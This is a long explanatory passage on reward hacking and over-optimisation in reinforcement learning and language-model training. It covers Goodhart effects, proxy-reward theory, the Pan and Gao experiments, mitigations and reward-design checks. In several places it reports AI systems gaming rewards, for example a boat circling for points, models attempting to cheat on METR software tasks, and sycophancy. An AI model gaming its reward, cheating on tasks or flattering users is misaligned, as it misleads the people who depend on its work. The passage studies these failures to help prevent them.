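OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit even though it never offered that personality. For Codex, its coding tool, the company added an instruction not to mention goblins.

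## What harder optimisation does to an imperfect reward

Designers usually check a proxy reward on behaviour they already have, such as human play, logged conversations or the output of an older policy. Training then searches for behaviour with an unusually high score. A score can be high because the policy does the task well or because the reward function contains an error, and a harder search turns up more of both. Records of people playing CoastRunners, for example, would not have revealed the fault in its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly notes that a reward model's accuracy on the original data doesn't guarantee good results once optimisation has changed which answers the policy gives.

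### Choosing the best of N

The effect appears even without learning. Suppose a system generates N answers, measures each one and keeps the one with the highest measurement. Each measurement is the answer's true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

With 10 answers, the highest measured value is 2.18 on average, of which 1.09 is true value and 1.09 is error. With 1,000 answers, it averages 4.58, and half of that is still error. Searching more answers gets the operator a better one, but the measurement also overstates its value by more.

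If the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The table uses a standard heavy-tailed curve, Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. Half of its errors lie within 0.82 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the bell curve, so everyday measurements would look only slightly worse.

| Answers to choose from | True value, bell-curve error | Winner's error, bell curve | True value, heavy-tailed error | Winner's error, heavy tail |
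|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.38 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.12 | 39.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.04 | 125 |

With heavy-tailed errors in the reward, the true value of the highest-scoring answer rises at first as more answers are sampled, then falls back towards that of an answer picked at random. Among thousands of answers, at least one has an error so large that it gets the highest score whatever its quality.

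*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the proxy's errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, demanding an ever higher proxy score eventually yields no gain in true value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, and true value has no upper limit, the gain grows without limit.

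Errors can also do harm without heavy tails if they favour a particular kind of answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Suppose the starting model gives A and B 49.5% of the time each, and C 1% of the time. The proxy correlates with quality because C rarely appears. We then train the model with the KL-penalised objective used for dialogue, in which a larger β means a weaker penalty. Average quality starts at 0.75, rises to 0.88 at β = 33, and falls to 0.64 at β = 200 and 0.40 at β = 500, while the average proxy reward rises throughout. Light training improves quality because it mostly replaces B with A, but heavy training then replaces A with C.

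### When a proxy cannot be hacked

An operator might hope to find a proxy that never goes wrong like this, however hard the training. Skalse and colleagues' theorem says when one exists. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

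Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, a pair of reward functions can be unhackable on it only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank the policies identically. An open set is, roughly, a policy and all those that differ from it by small changes in action probabilities. The set of all policies that may choose actions at random contains one. A safe proxy on that set must therefore rank policies exactly as the operator would, unless it gives them all the same return and is useless for training.

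A proxy reward that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe if the cleaning robot follows fixed plans, but it can rank a worse plan above a better one if the robot acts at random. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time, and nothing else, is worth 0.6 on the proxy and 0.6 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic 50% of the time, is worth 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 to the owner.

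Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set. The same is true of policies that are almost, but not completely, predictable.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, every reward function has a useful proxy that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. An unhackable proxy can therefore exist for an operator who chooses from saved policies, as Sony AI did, but the result doesn't guarantee that the operator's own proxy is unhackable. For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give examples where such a proxy exists and examples where none does, but no general rule. Their results assume a finite environment.

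The definition is strict because it counts any reversal, including harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues mention a dishwashing robot that could, in principle, solve climate change. Doing so would score badly on washing dishes, but training is very unlikely to find that behaviour. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* uses a base policy for comparison, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict.

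### Nine faulty rewards and more capable agents

Experiments can show how often training finds a harmful policy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and nine faulty proxies across the four tasks, trained agents on the proxies, and measured how much true reward the agents earned.

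The proxy rewards had three kinds of fault. Some gave the right terms the wrong weights (misweighting), some used the wrong quantities to express the aim (ontological), and some measured the right quantity in too few places (scope).

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No fall |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Sudden fall |
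| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 | Health cost too small | Weight | No fall |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | No fall |
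| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Gradual fall |

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, which ranged over a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. As further checks, they trained for longer, allowed finer control of the cars, and gave the COVID-19 agent better information by testing more of the population.

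In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but large networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose there are 20 cars. If one merges and everybody slows down, all 20 might travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops instead, the other 19 might travel at 30, which raises the average to 28.5 even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

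The sudden falls came when larger networks switched to a different behaviour of this kind. Results from the smaller networks would have given an operator little warning. Pan and colleagues also built three detectors that compared each policy with a trusted one. Each detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time on at least one task, where guessing would do so 50% of the time.

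Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have helped much either. It usually remained positive in fully trained agents, even where the true reward had fallen. The correlation is calculated across one policy's good and bad runs, but the operator needs to compare that policy with a safer one.

The count of five falls out of nine depends on some debatable choices. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, though many patients would call it better treatment. In Riverraid, by contrast, training for longer on the misweighted proxy lowered the true reward, but larger networks did not.

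### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation in dialogue would normally require people to judge answers at many stages of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to generate 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, treating its score as the true reward.

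They optimised in two ways: by choosing the best of $n$ answers, and by reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in the gold score was approximately

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α describes the early climb and β the later decline, and each method has its own values for them. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best of $n$. The gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 1.16. A better reward model that halved β would double the peak gain to 2.5, but reaching that peak would take about 200 billion answers, so in practice the operator would run out of computing time before the decline began.

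Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to $n$ = 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as proxy models got larger, so they could predict the peak score for a given size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The formulas also help identify the cause of the decline. Gao and colleagues show that independent bell-curve errors can slow the rise in true reward but not reverse it, as in the selection example. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after added length has stopped being useful.

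One result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and it over-optimised no more than the smaller policy. Perhaps both language models could already write the answers that exploited the proxy, whereas Pan and colleagues' small networks had not learned to stop cars on a slip road. This is a guess, because the comparison included only two policy sizes.

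The main weakness of the design is that its gold standard is a model rather than a person. Comparing a proxy with the gold model can show where the proxy departs from the judgements the gold model was trained on, but not where those judgements differ from what people want. The robot hand that only appeared to hold an object would have scored well with the gold model too.

### What later work confirms and revises

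Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much preference data a given amount of optimisation needs. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The $K$ part matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed, since $d = \sqrt{K}$. The $M$ part follows from the selection example. The highest of $N$ bell-curve values grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, so the data can't support a larger gain than the one from finding the best of those answers.

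An operator should therefore let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. More data also brings sharply diminishing returns, since doubling $M$ from 300,000 to 600,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 2.7%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain with exact labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, a plain logarithm fitted slightly better, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve. The labels again came from a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

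Harder optimisation of a proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall, as it does in the best-known curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is inaccurate but harmless, because it ranks every answer correctly. It also cites work from 2025 that found conditions under which the true reward improves steadily, declines immediately, or even declines and then improves.

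*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell without visibly rising first. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. If accuracy ever improved, it did so before step 15. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

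*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls over-optimisation remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. The gap between proxy and true reward does seem to grow consistently, but the point at which the true reward starts to fall seems to vary. Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor guide to that point because errors in a few unusual cases hardly affect a reward model's average accuracy, yet optimisation can make those cases common. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that average accuracy masked such errors in a visual reward model for robots.

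The problem persists in capable systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

### Stopping early

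If the true reward rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. This requires some measure of the true reward during training, such as regular human evaluation of samples. After version 12 failed, the CharacterFlywheel team at Meta adopted a cruder limit, a cap on how often the reward model should prefer a new version to the old one.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a cautious stopping rule for cases where nobody can measure the true reward. The rule relies on a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. It kept the true reward from declining in every test, but it often stopped too soon, losing an average of 10% to 44% of the reward depending on the environment.

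After stopping, the operator can collect new comparisons between the answers the policy now gives, retrain the reward model and continue. Under Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. With $\beta$ at 0.2, $d$ at 5 and four rounds, the gain is about 1.4. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. It also leaves out the cost of the extra human judgements.

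### Staying close to a trusted policy

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty used for dialogue models worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, about one answer in a billion has an error above 22,000. These errors average about 44,000. Suppose a policy gives such an answer once per 1,000 replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by about 44 while the true value of its answers hardly changes, yet its KL divergence is only 0.013.

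Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models, which mostly appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme rewards, but producing the best they found would have required far too much KL divergence to be worthwhile. This is reassuring about those two models, but errors in future rewards may have heavier tails. Capping the reward would prevent the extreme case, but the reward could then no longer distinguish between answers above the cap.

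*Correlated Proxies* proposes a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence. It divides the square of each new probability by the old probability, adds up the results and subtracts 1. Raising an outcome's probability from 10% to 20% gives a KL divergence of 0.04 and a χ² divergence of 0.11. The policy with the one-in-a-billion answers has a smaller KL divergence, 0.013, but a χ² divergence of about 1,000. A χ² penalty therefore discourages the policy from making very rare behaviour common.

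*Correlated Proxies* compares how often the two policies reach each state, not only which actions they choose. A car that steers slightly further left at every moment takes nearly the same actions as a careful driver, but it soon leaves the road.

The paper proves a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy when this penalty is applied. The more closely the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, the weaker the penalty can be. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and dialogue, penalising differences in the states reached gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions.

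The operator must start with a reasonable base policy and train an extra network to estimate the distance from it. The penalty is also hard to set because the correlation depends on the unknown true reward. A strong penalty rules out both good and bad behaviour that the base policy rarely shows.

### Several reward models, and pessimism

Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. In the bell-curve example, suppose four models make independent errors of the same size as before. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers by the models' average score gives a true value of 2.90, compared with 2.29 for a single model.

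Averaging works less well with heavy-tailed errors, because one enormous error can dominate the average. A pessimistic method instead uses the lowest of the four scores, or subtracts a penalty when the models disagree, much as the cooling filter in the Trane trials added a margin for uncertainty. An answer then needs a good score from every model to be selected. This requires more computation and rejects some good but unfamiliar answers, because the models tend to disagree on those too.

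Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimism reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, who wrote one of these studies, note in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons can share errors. If the raters tended to prefer confident answers, all four models may overrate confidence by a similar amount, and neither their average nor their lowest score will reveal it.

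## How practitioners choose a reward and check it

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. They write one, train a policy on it, watch its behaviour, and adjust the reward until they like the result. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The paper contrasts this with the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

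### An agent that must drink before it can eat

To see what trial and error produces, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty and then has to go back to the water. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible.

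A correct reward is easy to write: 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The participants could put any four numbers on the four possible states. This is what one of them chose:

| State | Correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

These numbers reward the wrong behaviour, even though they look reasonable as a ranking of how good each state is. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps (10), then gets thirsty and walks back (−9). It earns 3.7 in 28 steps. An agent that spends those 28 steps drinking can earn up to 8.4, and the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water forever.

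Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each state was by itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant in this second group pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5.

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a 10-dollar bonus for the ten best agents. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed in at least some layouts. All but one participant added some form of shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the correct reward.

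Most of the participants were graduate students, and seven were advanced undergraduates, so a team of experienced engineers might do better. But their task would usually be much harder, with no correct answer to check against.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

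In one experiment, researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. Changing the discount factor gave 0.04 to 0.12, though some of that reordering is legitimate, because discounting affects which behaviour is best.

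Across 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward produced about 232,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible million, with the DDQN algorithm, but 107 steps with A2C. Another 30 runs confirmed that the difference was not due to chance.

The evidence from the participants is weaker. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. But the threshold for "better" was only 20,000 steps, 2% of the maximum, and the researchers tested the rewards with standard settings instead of the participants' own. Some of the 15 may simply have chosen badly.

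If a team tunes its reward while using one algorithm and then tries a second algorithm on the same reward, overfitting gives the first an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues suspect a related problem with training time, since designers probably tune a reward on short runs and then train the final policy for much longer. Longer training can expose faults that short runs don't, as some of the experiments on over-optimisation showed.

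### The case for trial and error

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats revising the reward as a normal part of the job, as revision arguably is in all engineering. The designer of a self-driving car picks a reward that works in some typical traffic, finds a road where it leads to bad driving, and changes the reward. For many systems, revision never ends because new situations keep turning up after deployment.

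Watching a policy can also teach designers what they want. Sony AI's team could hardly have predicted that a large collision penalty would make a racing car pull over and wait for everyone to pass. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in cases like this, where the result changes the designer's idea of a good outcome. They also accept it for tuning shaping rewards, provided the designer keeps these separate from the true reward.

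Adjusting a reward by trial and error is comparable to ordinary engineering only if the team has a measure of success that is independent of the reward, and test conditions that it didn't use for tuning. An engineer who strengthens a bridge after a failed load test keeps the load the same, whereas a designer who adjusts the reward and then reports the return has changed both the design and the test. Sophy's developers had independent measures, since they used lap times and human test drivers to choose among versions. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the problem and another to help the algorithm learn, so that the designer can tune the second as freely as any other setting.

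### Eight checks on a written reward

Some faults in a reward function are visible before any training. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for such faults and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly using missing information that the papers' authors supplied.

| Check | Warning sign | Result in the driving papers |
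|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for outcomes | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a safety guarantee |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip earns a higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference points | The reward tolerates more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy misbehaves in a way that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one milder one |
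| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designers tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode | 9 of 10 |

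A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a reason to look more closely.

Many of the shaping terms resemble good advice for a learner driver. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The milder loophole in the table came from a reward that encouraged a racing car to stay in the middle of the track. Its designers noticed that this kept the car from taking the best line through bends.

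To check that a reward ranks outcomes correctly, the designer picks two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, which is the better outcome. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and −100 for a crash. On a one-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway earns 400 and the parked car earns 0. Seven of the nine rewards for which they could do this calculation also gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

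The method can also expose a flaw in a single reward term. Suppose a taxi's reward for progress is the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before leaving. Knox and colleagues write that they would much prefer the second taxi.

### How much risk a reward accepts

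The two rewards that passed this test failed the next one, which asks how likely a crash must be before staying parked earns more than driving. The designer needs three outcomes: a safe option (B), a gamble that succeeds (C) and a gamble that fails (A). If $p$ is the chance of success, the gamble and the safe option have equal value when

$$G(B)=p\,G(C)+(1-p)\,G(A)\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

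where $G$ is the return for each outcome. This value of $p$ is the indifference point. Suppose staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 10 and crashing halfway earns −50. Then $p$ is 50/60, or 83%, so a car that crashes on slightly fewer than one trip in six earns more on average than a car that never leaves.

At the indifference point, the car completes five trips for each one that ends in a crash halfway, so it drives 5.5 trip lengths per crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres, the reward favours driving as long as the car averages more than 55 kilometres between crashes.

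Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with American accident figures. Their standard was very lenient: the estimated crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest reward would favour driving with 2,000 times as many crashes as those drivers have. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and the others were research projects whose policies may never have been meant for public roads. The size of the gap still suggests that nobody had done this calculation.

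Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashing low, because an untrained agent crashes often. If the penalty is too high, the agent may learn never to move, like the walking robot that gets more reward by standing still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Seo and colleagues did something similar with their humanoids.

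### The same check in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse reward subtracts 10 for each late order and 100 for each collision between robots. Eleven late orders subtract 110, so a policy gets a higher reward by causing one collision if that is the only way to get all eleven orders out on time.

The check also works when a collision is possible but not certain. For example, slowing the robots down will certainly make some orders late, while keeping their speed will get every order out on time but may cause a collision.

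| Orders that slowing down would delay | Cost of slowing down | Collision risk at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% |
| 11 | 110 | None: keeping speed always earns more |

Operators can object more easily to a stated risk than to a pair of weights. An operator who agreed to penalties of 10 for a late order and 100 for a collision might be surprised to have accepted a 10% chance of a collision to avoid one late order.

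The right correction depends on whether the simulator models what happens after a collision. Suppose staff have to close the floor for hours, making 400 orders late. If the simulator leaves out the closure, the penalty should rise by 4,000 to cover those orders, which lowers the acceptable collision risk for avoiding one late order to about 0.24%. If the simulator includes the closure, the reward already accounts for the 400 late orders, and a higher penalty would count them twice, which is the error that the check for redundant attributes is meant to detect.

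Collisions with people are harder to price. Knox and colleagues propose putting every outcome in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a late order costs 10 dollars, one statistical life is worth the same as 1.16 million late orders. An operator who finds that comparison unacceptable probably wants a constraint on collisions instead of a price.

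### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

These checks test for particular faults. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes an overall score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A stakeholder, such as an expert in the task, ranks several trajectories (records of single runs), and software ranks the same ones by return. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.

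It can also include gambles, as in this example, which uses the same returns as before:

| Outcome | Return | Rank by return | Stakeholder's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of arrival, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The rankings agree on five of them and disagree on whether to stay parked or take the gamble. The formula is

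$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $Q$ is the number in opposite orders, $X_0$ is the number tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the stakeholder. There are no ties here, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The designer can calculate this score without training a policy or knowing the true reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the score. Neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the tasks have no fixed end and the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions.

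### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the Hungry-Thirsty task. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They made these choices with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings.

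| | Rewards only | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Share of choices that led to better policies | 65% | 93% | 95% |

With the rewards alone, 55% of the participants did no better than guessing. Average time fell by about half with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison also left out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

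The study used the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, both as the "expert" and to judge the trained policies. It therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a reliable ranking. A real expert's ranking may contain mistakes, and a reward that scores highly would then reproduce them.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a human judge and a harder task. They asked 11 practitioners to set all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the judge and compared 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which were shown to the participants. All 11 participants could see which clip in each pair earned the higher return, but only six also saw the coefficient.

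Policies trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The task's standard reward succeeded every time, so even the participants who had help fell well short of designing a good reward. They adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group, so the coefficient saved little of the tuning work.

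### What a perfect score can miss

Rewards with a coefficient of 1 can still differ in how much risk they make worthwhile. In the driving example, changing the return for a crash from −50 to −91 puts the gamble just below staying parked and raises the coefficient to 1. A crash return of −9,990 also gives a coefficient of 1. But driving is worthwhile at a crash risk of up to 9.9% with a return of −91, and only up to 0.1% with −9,990. The ranking would have to include gambles with smaller risks to distinguish the two rewards.

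More seriously, the coefficient covers only the behaviours in the ranking. A ranking of CoastRunners races played by humans would have left out circling in the lagoon, just as OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o left out sycophancy.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a varied set of trajectories, which they collect from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 such trajectories closely matched scores based on 1,200. This is encouraging, but Hungry-Thirsty is a small grid with four states to reward. In a larger task, a partly trained agent may not yet have found the exploit that a fully trained one will use.

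### Searching for failures automatically

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that people can't carry out the eight checks properly in a domain as complex as driving. They give the search for loopholes as an example, since nobody can work out by hand every behaviour that a driving reward might encourage. They want an automatic framework for validating rewards, and suggest starting with software that generates dangerous traffic scenarios.

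The objection is right about loopholes and missing attributes, because the designer doesn't know in advance what to look for. It is weaker for the comparison between crashing and staying parked. That check takes a few minutes of arithmetic, and seven of nine published rewards failed it. Shi and Knox also try to prevent some of these faults earlier by deriving the reward from stated objectives.

A method by He and Dragan searches for situations in which the current reward is likely to fail. The software treats the designer's reward as evidence about the true one and keeps a set of candidate rewards that would explain it. For example, if the designer has tested the reward only on clear roads, candidates with very different penalties for passing close to an obstacle fit equally well. The software then proposes the road layout expected to narrow the set most, perhaps one with an obstacle beside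 the lane. The designer writes a reward that works there, and the process repeats.

In a simplified task where a car had to merge into the left lane, this method improved driving on unseen roads faster than the alternatives. It needs a simulator and a broad set of possible environments, but not a list of forbidden outcomes. He and Dragan acknowledge that a car can still fail unexpectedly in conditions far outside those environments.

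Other methods train a second system to make the policy under test fail. This system controls the surroundings, such as the movements of pedestrians, and earns a reward when the policy fails. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes a version that searches for scenarios where one policy fails and another succeeds. An operator could use it to find what a new policy does worse than the old one.

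The search needs a definition of failure, and the policy's own reward is a poor basis for one. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) looks for episodes with low reward but adds other signals, including an estimate of how likely a fault is, because a reward rarely covers every fault. A search for low reward would also miss reward hacking like that of the boat in the lagoon, which had an excellent score. Designers can find such cases by searching for episodes with a high reward and a poor result on an independent measure, or by having people review the highest-scoring episodes.

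Test agents can also hack their own rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) warns that they may collect intermediate rewards indefinitely or force an episode to end early. For example, if a simulated pedestrian earns points for being close to a robot, it may learn to walk beside the robot for the whole test without stepping in front of it.

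## Rewards inferred from evidence or written by a model

Checking a reward starts with a formula that somebody has already written. Researchers have also tried to depend less on that formula by treating it as evidence of what the designer wanted, deriving the reward from people's answers to questions, or having a language model write the formula.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is based on the fact that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of the designer's aims in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere. The method takes the written reward, a model of the environment it was meant for, and a set of candidates for the true reward, and returns a probability for each candidate.

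Every candidate is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain that a robot crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the true weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts when the robot follows the written reward in the training environment. The method assumes that

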